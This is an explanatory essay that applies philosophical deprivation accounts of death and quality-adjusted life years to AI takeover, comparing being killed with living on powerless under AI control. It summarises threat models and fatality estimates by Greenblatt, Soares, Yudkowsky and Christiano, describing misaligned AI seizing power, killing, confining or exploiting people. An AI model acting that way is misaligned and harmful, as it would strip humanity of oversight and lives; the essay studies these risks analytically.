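# What a person loses by being killed in an AI takeover, compared with living on without power

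## The two outcomes: being killed and living on without power

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that act against their developers' intentions, gain effectively all power against their developers' wishes. A takeover can happen without human extinction, though discussions often treat the two as the same. The systems might kill everyone, kill only some people, or leave nearly everyone alive but without control of the world. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) uses the term "takeover catastrophe" for loss of control over the future, loss of the capacity to lead a flourishing life, and extinction. People alive at the time have a reason to distinguish these outcomes, since they would die in some and go on living in others.

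Philosophical work on why death is bad for the person who dies can help us estimate how much each of those people would lose by dying and how much by living on without power. On the deprivation account, death is bad for a person because, and to the extent that, it takes away good life the person would otherwise have had. The size of the loss therefore depends on a comparison between lives, which requires a reasonably exact description of both outcomes. Being killed is the easier one to describe. For the other, "custody" here means the situation of people left alive after a takeover, whose survival and conditions depend on AI systems they cannot control.

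### Who would die

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales gives a reason AI systems might try to take power. Money, technology and political influence help with almost any goal, so a system pursuing almost any goal has some reason to gather them. Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably. But even someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely can ask how bad it would be for the people it affected.

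Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried in 2025 to estimate how many of those people would die. Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes three routes to mass death. AI systems might kill large numbers of people to take power or keep it, though strong systems would have less reason to do this than weak ones because they could win without it. Industrial expansion might kill people as a by-product by destroying the human habitat, for instance if the AIs boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for energy and material. Or an AI might want people dead, perhaps because humans feature so heavily in its training that it develops preferences about them in particular.

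However, an AI would need to give up very little to spare people. Greenblatt reckons that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach. An AI with even a slight wish to keep people alive could therefore do so with little sacrifice. That wish might come from its own preferences, or from trade with other powerful beings who care about human survival, such as an alien civilisation. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* similarly argues that a misaligned AI which thinks it may one day meet other observers could have selfish reasons to preserve humanity. A slight wish would do much less to restrain an AI that needed mass killing to win, or one that wanted people dead.

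Greenblatt's arithmetic begins with industrial expansion. The chance that the AIs have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive is about 85%, and the chance that a slight motivation fails to save them is about 20%. It could fail because the AI is impatient and finds even a month's delay expensive, because rival AIs are racing one another and cannot coordinate, or because an AI with a very small priority never gets round to acting on it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that the motivation exists and is enough. Greenblatt then improves the odds a little, for a 30% chance of some much larger motivation and for the possibility that the AIs do not want to expand fast. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, a figure that includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The estimates for all three routes, each conditional on a takeover,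 are these:

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation |
| Active wish to kill or harm people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |

The figures in the last row assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. Greenblatt puts the overall chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points and brings the expected share of living people who die to about half.

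Greenblatt defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it, and counts some people whom the AI alters or uploads without their consent as dead. For someone alive now, the expected share of people killed is more useful than the probability of extinction. It implies that, if a takeover happened, a person with no reason to think they were at more or less risk than anyone else would have about a 50% chance of being killed.

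All the inputs are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. The most doubtful step is the inference that an AI with slight concern for people would let them survive. A billionth of the reachable universe may still be an entire galaxy, and an AI that simply chose the option it ranked higher would take the galaxy and let the people die. Slight concern saves people only if the AI devotes a fixed small fraction of its resources to them, however much it has. Greenblatt has this kind of concern in mind, but training may or may not produce it.

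Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied to Greenblatt that they agree on the main point, which is that a rogue superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) would permanently ruin the future and would at best reduce humanity to something like zoo animals. Soares is more doubtful that an AI would keep humans even in that state. He thinks any weak preference it had about humans would probably get distorted, and that the people alive now would probably not be what best satisfied it. Soares and Yudkowsky argue this at length in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the book's website. They compare such an AI to human conservationists, who might well remove agonising parasites from nature if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to change it.

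Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, took the other side of this argument in 2023, in comments under Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*. Christiano thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He argued that humans care a little about what other creatures want, even when those creatures are powerless, and that someone trying to help a weaker species would notice that it did not want to die. In the same year, Christiano put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one within ten years of powerful AI at 11%. Greenblatt's later estimate is close to this, but the agreement adds little confidence to either estimate because both rely on much the same considerations.

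The disagreement is about what form an AI's slight concern for humans would take. If the AI cared a little about what existing people want, they would probably live. If it instead had a slight preference that humans of some kind exist, the people alive now might not survive, or might live in a state they would hate. The case for the kinder form relies heavily on the single example of humans, who have not always been kind to weaker creatures.

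### What custody could be like

Bales distinguishes three ways people might lose power to AI. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over where civilisation goes. Domination is illegitimate power over people, whether or not the AI ever uses it. Incapacitation is the loss of a person's ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and finding something worth doing. Everyone in custody would be disenfranchised, and nearly everyone would be dominated, at least in the sense that the AI could interfere with them at will. The degree of incapacitation could differ enormously between forms of custody.

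In the mildest form of living on without power, people would be comfortable and free in daily life. They would work, marry, argue and travel much as before, but would have no say in the large decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) allows for this, describing permanent disempowerment as compatible with biological survival and material prosperity. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* goes further, arguing that a superintelligence that decided to keep humanity at all would have no reason to do it badly, and could make human life about as good as the resources allotted to humans permit. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) starts from a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made in 1970: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners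 are still pets. How much that status would reduce a person's well-being is a separate question.

People kept in confinement would live narrower lives. Greenblatt points out that an AI that cared only slightly about people might still destroy the biosphere and keep them in shelters. Soares and Yudkowsky write about a "terrarium", and imagine an AI that separates people so that they cannot kill each other. They use these cases to illustrate how many ways an AI could care slightly about humans, and do not expect any particular one.

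Custody could also be harsh. An AI might satisfy people's wishes for spite and vengeance along with their better ones, and fill their small world with cruelty. It might also exploit them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an acquisitive AI that chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them. It finds that even when people can't escape, the AI takes only part of what they make, because they can threaten to produce no more than they need to subsist. That threat works only while the AI wants what people produce, and after a takeover by systems that outdo humans at everything, it might want nothing from them. Some outcomes could be worse than death for the people in them. Greenblatt mentions that this could happen if an AI harmed people to carry out a threat against another party.

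Any of these lives might end early, because an AI that spares people during the takeover could still kill them later, and they could not make it keep to its decision to spare them. If it kills someone after fifteen years in custody, a measure of that person's loss should include both the years in custody and the killing.

### The loss to a person and the loss to the world

What is good for a person makes that person's own life go better, and it may differ from what makes the world better. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and took humanity's place, given that humans succeeded earlier forms of life. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Yudkowsky quote Sutton and answer that it matters whether people now alive are killed as well as how the future goes. Even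 if the AIs that replaced humanity made the world better, that would not benefit the people they killed.

The philosopher Émile Torres makes a related distinction between going extinct, the process or event in which people die out, and being extinct, the condition that follows, in which there are no people. Some philosophers hold that extinction is bad only because of what happens while humanity is going extinct, such as suffering and lives cut short. Others also count losses from being extinct, such as the future generations who will never live, or long projects, like a complete science of the universe, that nobody will finish. If everyone freely chose to have no children, humanity would eventually be extinct without anyone having been killed.

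Of the two outcomes, only extinction includes the loss that each person now alive would suffer by being killed. That loss would be the same if other people survived elsewhere and repopulated the Earth. It does not include the value of future generations, however great that value is.

Killing and custody look further apart when the long-run future is left out. Greenblatt thinks that, on typical worldviews, it should make little difference to what anyone does whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90%, and notes that even without extinction the future would probably be much less good. To someone concerned mainly with the long-run future, a takeover that kills everyone and one that kills nobody can look similar, because humanity loses control of the future either way. But a woman of thirty would lose the rest of her life in the first takeover and some of its value in the second.

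### Counting years of life

Comparing those losses requires a unit that accounts for both how long and how well a person lives. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year for this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies it to AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he asks when it would be best to develop superintelligence, considering only the effects on people who already exist.

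A quality-adjusted year is one year of life multiplied by a quality weight, a number for how good the year is for the person living it. An ordinary good year has weight 1. A year no better than being dead has weight 0, and a year worse than that has a weight below 0. Ten years at weight 0.6 come to 6 quality-adjusted years, the same total as six ordinary good ones. In general, for a person with *n* years ahead and a weight *q* for each of them,

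total = *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ.

The sum is only as reliable as its weights, and it can miss things that people care about. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one objection was that people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. The reply was that studying one element at a time can help when ethics is complicated. That is a fair defence of the method as long as nobody treats that element as all that matters. A parent may care far more about their children being killed in a takeover than about losing any number of years of their own life.

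A standard example makes it possible to try different methods on the same three people: a newborn with 80 years left to live, a 30-year-old with 50 and an 80-year-old with 10. Without a takeover, each of those years has quality 1. In custody, the three live just as long, but each year has quality 0.6.

| Person | Years ahead | Quality-adjusted years without a takeover | Quality-adjusted years in custody |
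|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 80 | 80 | 48 |
| 30-year-old | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 80-year-old | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Someone killed on the day of the takeover has no further years, so their total is 0. All these figures, including the 0.6 weight for quality of life under AI rule, are assumptions chosen to show how the methods work. Comfortable custody might deserve a weight near 1, and cruel custody a weight below 0. Equal lifespans are also a simplification, since an AI in control could shorten lives or greatly lengthen them.

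The measurement goes in this order:

1. Fix the outcomes: death at the time of the takeover, or custody of a given length and quality.
2. Choose the baseline, which is the future to compare them with.
3. Weigh each future year by the strength of the psychological ties between the person now and the same person then.
4. Check that whoever lives on in custody is still that person, in the sense that matters.
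5. Put a value on a life without power.
6. Allow for very long lives and for risk.
7. Test the result against the Epicurean view that being dead is not bad for the person who has died.

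## Choosing what the death is compared with

Two people can agree about every detail of life in custody and still disagree about how bad it is compared with being killed, because they have different ideas of the future that the takeover destroyed. That future is the baseline, and the choice of baseline greatly changes some answers but leaves one unchanged.

### Death as the loss of good life

The modern form of the deprivation account comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970). Nagel argued that if death is bad for the person who dies, it must be because of what it takes away, since being dead is not unpleasant. Bach had more of the good of being alive than Schubert did, because he lived longer. But Shakespeare has not suffered more from death than Proust, who died three centuries after him, because each man's loss is the life he would have gone on to live.

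Bare survival has no value on Nagel's view. Nagel thought almost everyone would be indifferent between dying immediately and falling immediately into a coma, then dying twenty years later without waking. So if an AI kept people unconscious and never woke them, they would lose as much as the people it killed. If it woke them after three hundred years and let them live out their lives, Nagel would not count the gap itself as a misfortune, although waking to find everyone they knew dead surely would be one.

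The account also covers losses that fall short of death. Nagel describes an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies the few desires he still has. The man does not mind his condition, but it is still a disaster for him because of the life he could have been living. People in comfortable custody might lose far less than he did. But they could lose a great deal without noticing, so their contentment would not show that they had lost nothing.

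A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain affect how well a life goes, may deny that anyone can suffer a misfortune without feeling it. The philosopher John Broome replies in *Goodness is reducible to betterness* (1993) that the deprivation account does not depend on settling this dispute. If a computer fault stops someone from ever hearing about a lottery prize they would have enjoyed, the fault is bad for them even on the hedonist's view, whether or not they find out about it, because their life contains less pleasure than it would have.

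### The formula and three baselines

The simplest way to turn this idea into a quantity is to compare two whole lives:

loss = value of the life the person would have had − value of the life the person actually has.

Jeff McMahan, in the *Foreword* to the 2019 collection *Saving People from the Harm of Death*, calls this the Life Comparative Account. The account applies to any event, including a takeover that leaves people alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) illustrates it with Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25 and would otherwise have gone on to have 25 good years and then five of suffering. Her death is bad for her because the good years outweigh the bad ones. If those 25 years had been bad enough, her death would have been good for her.

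The years a person has already lived are part of every life being compared, so they cancel. Let *P* be the value of the life so far, *N* the value that the baseline future would add, and *C* the value that custody would add. The baseline life is then worth *P* + *N*. Someone who dies in the takeover has a life worth *P*, so they lose *N* compared with the baseline. Someone who lives on in custody has a life worth *P* + *C*, so they lose *N* − *C*.

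In practice *N* and *C* are sums of quality-adjusted years, which is a simplification. Broome points out in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life* (2012) that later years can add value to earlier ones. For example, a woman who has spent a decade on a book may gain more from the year she finishes it than that year would be worth by itself. If custody let her finish, its value to her would be higher than the sum. The sum also counts every year equally, however weak the psychological ties between the person now and the person who would live it.

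Using the formula requires choosing which life the person would otherwise have had. For someone the AI kills, there are at least three candidates: a life in custody if the AI had spared them, an ordinary life if there had been no takeover, or a much longer life if developers had built a superintelligence that behaved well and helped to end ageing. Bostrom's figure for this longer life is about 1,400 years, and the sums below give each of those years a quality of 1.

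For the 30-year-old in the standard example, custody is worth 30 quality-adjusted years (50 years at 0.6). The three baselines give these results:

| Baseline | Cost of being killed (*N*) | Cost of custody (*N* − *C*) | Difference (*C*) | Cost of custody as a share of the cost of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| Ordinary life | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Very long life | 1,400 | 1,370 | 30 | 98% |

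The difference column never changes because *N* drops out of the subtraction:

*N* − (*N* − *C*) = *C*.

Being killed is worse than custody by exactly the value of the life in custody, whatever the baseline. But the ratio in the last column does depend on it:

(*N* − *C*) / *N* = 1 − *C*/*N*.

As *N* grows, *C*/*N* shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 100%.

Two writers can therefore agree completely about *C*, yet one can say that custody is nearly as bad as death and the other that it is far better. The first is comparing custody with 1,400 good years, and people in custody lose about 98% of them. The second is comparing it with the fifty years a woman of thirty could expect anyway, of which she keeps the equivalent of thirty. Both ratios are correct. On either view, a person in custody would lose the same 30 quality-adjusted years if the AI killed them, so the 98% does not mean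 that they have little reason to care whether it does.

The baseline also affects how the ratio varies with age. On the ordinary baseline, it is 40% for everyone in the standard example, because each person lives as many years in custody as they would have otherwise, and those years keep 60% of their value. If all three people could have lived another 1,400 years, the newborn would lose about 97% as much from custody as from death, and the 80-year-old 99.6%. The figure is higher for the 80-year-old because they would have fewer years in custody but miss out on the same 1,400 years.

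The high ratios come from comparing a very long life with custody of ordinary length. An AI that had taken control might also know how to end ageing, and might do so for the people it kept. If the 30-year-old lived for 1,400 years in custody at quality 0.6, *C* would be 840, and on the long baseline the person would lose 40% as much from custody as from death. On the ordinary baseline, custody would be an enormous gain. If the person instead lived for fifty years in custody at quality −0.2, *C* would be −10, and being killed would be better for them than custody by 10 quality-adjusted years on every baseline. Since the choice of baseline doesn't affect whether it is better to be killed or kept, people who disagree about that must disagree about *C*.

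### Which future would the person have had?

Nagel saw that the deprivation account needs some limit on which futures count. Keats's death in his twenties seems tragic and Tolstoy's at 82 does not, since Keats lost many years that Tolstoy got to live. But Nagel doubted that this makes Tolstoy's loss small. From the outside, humans have a natural lifespan of not much more than a century, but people experience their own futures as open-ended, and from that view death at any age cuts off goods that could have gone on indefinitely. Nagel remarked that blindness is no misfortune for a mole, but he left it unsettled whether a limit that is normal for a species can be a misfortune for its members.

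McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), objects that the open-ended baseline is arbitrary. We can imagine a dead man going on to have a wonderful life, but just as easily a terrible one, compared with which his death was good for him. If imaginable good futures were enough to make a death bad, it would also be hard to see how euthanasia could benefit anyone. McMahan instead compares the death with what would actually have happened if the person had not died when and how they did. Usually they would have lived for a limited time and then died of something else, which explains why it is generally worse to die at thirty than at eighty.

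McMahan also assumes that we can ignore possible worlds in which ageing stops, because they are too unlike the actual one. This was reasonable in 1988, but it is harder to assume about a world in which AI systems can seize control of everything, since systems that capable might have made rapid progress in medicine if they had behaved well.

When it is uncertain what would have happened, McMahan suggests weighting each possible good by how probable it would have been. This gives a baseline between the ordinary life and the very long one. Suppose that without a takeover the 30-year-old would have had a 10% chance of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of 50. The expected value of their future would be

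0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 50 = 185,

so custody would cost them 155, or 84% of the cost of death. Even a 1% chance of the long life would raise the expected value to 63.5 and the ratio to 53%. A small probability of a very long life goes a long way in this calculation.

Some philosophers would resist counting the small probability at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who decides to give away a winning lottery ticket but has a fatal stroke before handing it over. The stroke leaves the intended recipient much worse off than they would have been, but it sounds wrong to say that it harmed them. Kai Draper explains this by arguing that people aren't harmed by missing goods they were very unlikely to get. If Draper is right, the long baseline is appropriate only for people who had a decent chance of the long life. There is no agreed figure for a decent chance, and any cut-off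 would awkwardly imply that a tiny change in probability could turn no loss into a loss of centuries.

### Deaths with more than one cause

Suppose an AI kills a thirty-year-old woman on Monday, and a rival AI would have killed her on Tuesday. Philosophers call a death like hers overdetermined, meaning that something else would have killed the person at about the same time. If we compare her death with what would have happened had the first AI not killed her, she lost one day. But if the rival had killed her on Tuesday instead, with nothing else threatening her, the same kind of comparison would put her loss at almost fifty years. It seems strange that she should lose so much less by dying a day sooner.

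McMahan compares two such cases. In the first, a bus kills two men of about thirty, Joe and Schmoe. Joe had a disease without symptoms that would have killed him within two months. McMahan thinks Joe therefore lost much less than Schmoe did in the accident, and that someone who knew about the disease and could save only one of them should have saved Schmoe. In the second, a soldier called Ivan shoots and kills a young cavalry officer during the charge of the Light Brigade. If Ivan hadn't shot him, another soldier, Boris, would have killed him a few seconds later. In this case it is absurd to say that the officer lost only a few seconds of life.

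McMahan proposes removing the whole chain of causes that led to the death, which he calls its transitive cause, along with anything that could not have happened without that chain. We then ask how the person would have fared under the same laws of nature. The chain behind Ivan's shot runs back through the battle to the Crimean War. Without the war, Boris would not have been aiming at the officer either, so the officer would probably have lived for decades. Joe, however, would still have his disease if the causes of the bus accident were removed.

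How much the woman lost likewise depends on where the two AIs came from. If the same race between developers produced both, her position is like the officer's, and she lost about fifty years. If the first AI killed her the day before she would have died of an unrelated illness, her position is like Joe's.

Applied to a takeover, the proposal also helps to choose between the three baselines. It rules out custody, because the takeover is part of what led to the killing and so must be removed too. It may also rule out the very long life. If the causes include the development of powerful AI, removing them also removes the well-behaved superintelligence that might have ended ageing, which leaves the ordinary life. Someone could reply that powerful AI was only a background condition and that the cause was a failure in how developers trained it. The long life would then still be possible. McMahan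 distinguishes causes from conditions, and says that the oxygen Ivan breathed was merely a condition of the officer's death, but he relies on our intuitive sense of the distinction and does not analyse it. For the 30-year-old, the loss could be 50 or 1,400, depending on whether we intuitively regard AI research as a cause or a condition.

In his 2002 book *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan continued to hold that overdetermined deaths can be small harms. Matthew Hanser, in *Where's the Harm in Dying?* (2005), challenges this view with the case of a man whom one person kills in the morning and whom a group of hit men would have killed later that day. On McMahan's view, the man suffers almost no harm if the first killer kills him and great harm if the hit men do. Hanser finds this unacceptable. McMahan answers that the man does suffer a large overall loss, but that we can't attribute it to his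 actual death alone, because it also depends on what the hit men would have done. To count the whole loss as the harm of his death, we would have to ignore the hit men, and then perhaps a bus that would have run him over the following week, and it is unclear where to stop.

Hanser's own account has no baseline. On this view, a person who dies loses the basic powers of a living thing, and this is a harm because those powers are important goods, however soon something else would have destroyed them. Dying would then be about equally harmful for the newborn, the 30-year-old and the 80-year-old. Custody, it seems, would be harmful in a different way, because people would lose whichever other important powers the AI took from them. His account avoids the puzzle about the rival AIs. But years of life still matter, since Hanser thinks that rescue is a greater benefit to someone who would live for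 twenty more years than to someone who would live for ten. So the benefit of being spared by an AI would still depend on how long custody lasted and how good it was.

The cancelling result makes the puzzle less troubling even for someone who keeps the life-comparative formula. If the first AI spares the woman, she gets one day of custody, worth 0.6 of a day, before the rival kills her. Relative to an ordinary life, she loses 50 quality-adjusted years if she dies on Monday and about 49.998 if she dies on Tuesday. The takeover deprives her of almost everything, but the first AI's decision to kill her makes almost no difference to how much she loses. Both claims can be true because they answer different questions. Neither settles how wrong it was to kill her. McMahan himself thinks that killing a person is wrong mainly because it fails to respect them, however many years they lose.

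### Whether a decision needs a measure of loss

The search for the right baseline may seem unnecessary. Broome thinks that Nagel's question whether it is terrible to die at 82 is almost empty. Dying at 82 is better than dying at 81 and worse than dying at 84, and Broome thinks such comparisons leave out no significant fact about the death's value. He thinks McMahan's search for a baseline, likewise, can only tell us what we mean when we call a death bad. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, takes a similar position in a chapter called *Against 'the badness of death'*. On this view, a decision requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, and a separate measure of how bad death is adds nothing.

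McMahan's example of Mort supports the point. Mort is dying of cancer at thirty, and the immediate threat is a haemorrhage. His death is a tragedy compared with a life in which he never had cancer, but it may be a mercy compared with surviving the haemorrhage and living for a few more days in agony. McMahan accepts that doctors deciding whether to prevent the haemorrhage should think about those few days, because they cannot give him a life without cancer. Similarly, once a takeover has happened, a person choosing between death and custody needs to know only whether *C* is above zero, because the ordinary life and the very long one are no longer available.

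A bare ranking stops being enough when the results of a choice are uncertain. Broome argues that we then have to know how much better one outcome is than another, so that we can weigh the outcomes by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a takeover in which the AI would kill half of all people and keep the rest in custody. One project would reduce the share it killed from 50% to 40%. Another would reduce the chance of a takeover from 20% to 19%. For the 30-year-old, the first project is worth

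0.2 × 0.1 × 30 = 0.6 quality-adjusted years.

A takeover would leave them with 15 on average, so the second project is worth 0.01 × (50 − 15) = 0.35 if they would otherwise have an ordinary life, and 0.01 × (1,400 − 15) = 13.85 if they would otherwise have a very long one. The first project is therefore better for them if the alternative is an ordinary life, and the second is much better if it is a very long one. A ranking that put no takeover first, custody second and death last would be the same in both cases, so they could not use it to choose between the projects.

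This calculation uses the values of three outcomes: 0 for death, 30 for custody, and 50 or 1,400 for a life with no takeover. It doesn't measure how bad death is. Subtracting the value of the no-takeover life from each outcome turns these values into losses, but it changes no decision, because it lowers every outcome by the same amount. So Greaves and Broome are right that someone can choose without a measure of loss, provided the ranking also covers risky options or shows how much better one outcome is than another. But the person choosing still needs a forecast of how people would live if there were no takeover. That forecast may be very uncertain, but it concerns what would happen, whereas choosing a baseline is partly a decision about which comparison to make.

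A measure of loss is more useful for understanding what a takeover would do to someone than for deciding what to do about it. It separates the loss caused by the killing from the loss that comes with any takeover. On the ordinary baseline, a 30-year-old who is killed loses 50 quality-adjusted years. They would have lost 20 of those even if the AI had spared them, so the killing accounts for the other 30. On the long baseline, the killing accounts for the same 30 years out of 1,400. Travis Rebello, in *Living in the Shadow of Death* (2019), points out that claims about the evil of death could be stated entirely in terms of better and worse without changing their substance, though this would be inconvenient.

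The baseline also affects how we should feel about a loss. McMahan wants a single overall evaluation of a death partly because we could use it to judge how much pity is appropriate, which we can't do with the doctors' comparison. But he doesn't think pity should just depend on the size of the loss. A man who longs to visit distant parts of the universe is unfortunate that he can't go, but nobody pities him, because no one could reasonably have expected to make the trip. If a woman of thirty in custody never had good reason to expect more than an ordinary lifespan, pity for her should depend much more on the 20 quality-adjusted years she could have counted on than on the other 1,350.

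## Weighing future years by psychological connection

The life-comparative formula counts every year equally, so the newborn's death is the greatest loss in the standard example. If people begin to exist before they are born, as nearly everyone assumes, the formula implies that the greatest possible loss is a death just after they begin to exist.

McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering* (2019), finds this very hard to believe. He thinks people begin to exist when the foetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, probably close to 28 weeks after conception, and he doubts that a foetus of that age loses more by dying than a teenager does. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the harm done by different diseases, uses this formula to count lost years from birth onwards. McMahan points out that it therefore gives priority to saving a certain number of very premature infants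 over saving a larger number of children of about ten.

His alternative, the time-relative interest account, is still a deprivation account, but it gives each future good less weight the weaker the psychological connection between the person now and the person who would enjoy it.

### Why identity is not what matters

The case for this discount begins with the philosopher Derek Parfit, who challenged an assumption most people make, that they have a special reason to care about their own future because it will happen to them. He used an imaginary case called Division, which McMahan retells in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* (2023). One of three identical triplets has a fatally injured body. His brothers' bodies and brain stems still work, but both brothers have lost their cerebral hemispheres. A surgeon puts one of the man's two hemispheres into each brother's head, and each hemisphere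 stays conscious throughout.

Parfit imagines a surgeon who transplants each hemisphere of a man's brain into the body of a different brother. People can survive the loss of a hemisphere, so if the surgeon had destroyed one and transplanted the other, the man would apparently have survived in his brother's body. But he can't be both of the people who wake up after the double transplant, because they are two different people. Parfit concludes that the man ceases to exist, but that most of what mattered to him in going on living continues in each of them. If so, it is rational to care about one's future because of the relations that identity normally consists of, not because of identity itself.

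Outside imaginary cases, these psychological relations hold only within a single life. Distinguishing them from identity still matters because they can be stronger or weaker even though identity is all or nothing. A woman of thirty will be the same person next week and at eighty, but her psychological connection to herself at eighty is much weaker. If these relations are what matter, it can be rational for her to care more about next week than about her life at eighty.

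McMahan names three of them:

- **Psychological connections** are direct links between mental states at different times, such as an experience and a later memory of it, a desire and its later satisfaction, or a belief that lasts.
- **Psychological continuity** consists of overlapping chains of these links. A man of eighty may have forgotten being ten, but he can remember being forty-five, and at forty-five he could remember being ten.
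- **Continuity of consciousness** holds as long as the same brain keeps its capacity for consciousness, even if everything in the mind changes.

McMahan adds the third to Parfit's list. He imagines a process that erases all his memories, beliefs and desires while his brain stays conscious, after which someone tortures his body. It seems rational for him to fear the torture, although no psychological connection would remain. He thinks this continuity alone gives much less reason, if any, to care about benefits, especially distant ones. He also counts a psychological connection only if both mental states belong to the same working brain. Parfit did not require this, and the requirement matters for uploads.

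In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan says the strength of the psychological ties depends on how much of a person's mental life lasts, how rich it is, and how far its earlier and later states refer to each other (quoted in Joseph Millum's *Age and Death*, 2015). A newborn has very little of any of these, because it has no plans, no idea that it has a future, and hardly any beliefs or character traits to carry forward.

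The argument is less secure for McMahan than for Parfit. Parfit thinks a person's identity consists in psychological ties, so it makes sense for concern to weaken as those ties do. In a review of *The Ethics of Killing*, Dennis McKerlie (2005) notes that McMahan thinks identity can survive when the ties are very weak, and so needs another reason for giving them so much weight. McMahan relies on our reactions to examples, such as a cure for a fatal disease that would wipe out the patient's memory and transform their personality. Someone who would gladly take that cure for their own sake has little reason to discount future years in this way.

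### The formula and the three ages

On McMahan's account, the strength of a person's interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit when it comes and on the strength of the relations between the person now and the person then. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them and add up the results:

interest at time *t* = *q*₁*w*₁ + *q*₂*w*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*w*ₙ

*q*₁ is the quality weight of the first year after *t*, and *w*₁ is that year's connection weight, from 0 to 1. If every connection weight is 1, the sum is the ordinary total of quality-adjusted years.

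Broome discusses a formula that looks similar, in which each period of a life has its own weight, so that later years might count for more than earlier ones. But Broome's weight for each period is fixed, and the total measures how good the whole life is. In McMahan's account, a year's weight depends on when in the person's life we assess it. The year in which a woman turns sixty has a low weight when she is five and a high one when she is fifty-nine.

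McMahan gives no function for the connection weights, so any figures are only an illustration. Suppose that the weight starts at 1 and falls continuously by 3% a year. It is then about 0.74 after ten years, 0.5 after 23 and 0.22 after fifty. Suppose also that a newborn's weights are all a tenth of an adult's, because a newborn has so little mental life to carry forward. For an adult with *n* years ahead at quality 1, the sum is

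(1 − e^(−0.03*n*)) / 0.03.

For the 30-year-old, the sum is (1 − 0.223) / 0.03, or about 25.9. The newborn's 80 years come to 30.3, which is multiplied by 0.1 to give 3.0. Each person's sum is also what they lose by being killed in the takeover instead of living an ordinary life.

| Person | Cost of death, every year counted equally | Cost of death, years weighted by connection | Weighted years kept in custody |
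|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 80 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 30-year-old | 50 | 25.9 | 15.5 |
| 80-year-old | 10 | 8.6 | 5.2 |

The newborn's loss goes from the greatest to the smallest. The 30-year-old's loss falls by about half, and the 80-year-old's hardly changes, because ten years is too short for psychological ties to weaken much.

Each person still loses 40% as much in custody as by dying, because both losses cover the same years and are discounted equally. (The discount has a larger effect on this ratio if one future lasts for centuries.) The baseline still cancels out, so being killed is worse than custody by the figure in the last column. When every year counts equally, the newborn gains most by being spared and the 80-year-old gains least, but with the connection weights, the 30-year-old gains most and the newborn least.

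The newborn's rank depends almost entirely on the multiplier of 0.1. Millum uses 0.25 in an example, which would raise the newborn's loss to 7.6, still just below the 80-year-old's. The newborn would lose more than the 80-year-old if the multiplier were above about 0.29, and more than the 30-year-old if it were above about 0.85. The order of the two adults is much more stable. Even if the ties weakened by 10% a year, the 30-year-old would still lose more than the 80-year-old, 9.9 compared with 6.3.

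It is also unclear how soon in childhood the multiplier should reach 1. Millum thinks that five-year-olds already have what they need for a strong interest in their future, since they understand past and future, form lasting memories and make close friends. A five-year-old with 75 years ahead and full connection weights would lose 29.8, more than the 30-year-old. McMahan has tended to put the worst age to die later than five, but he concedes that it might come before adolescence. The account therefore reduces the loss only for the very youngest, and gives no general reason to think that children lose less than adults in a takeover.

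### How connected people feel to their later selves

*Temporal Integration and the Basis of Moral Equality* (Nulty, 2026) draws on Hal Hershfield's 2011 review of psychological research on how close people feel to their future selves. In one study, people who felt more similar to their future selves had accumulated more assets. In a brain-imaging study, some participants showed almost the same pattern of activity when they thought about their future selves as when they thought about another person, while others showed a pattern close to the one for their current selves. The participants whose brain activity differed most between thinking about their current and future selves also discounted future rewards most steeply.

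In a third study, an experiment, students who saw a virtual-reality version of their future selves then put more money into a hypothetical retirement account than students who saw their current selves. Nulty reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and none of them provides a yearly rate that could replace the assumed 3%.

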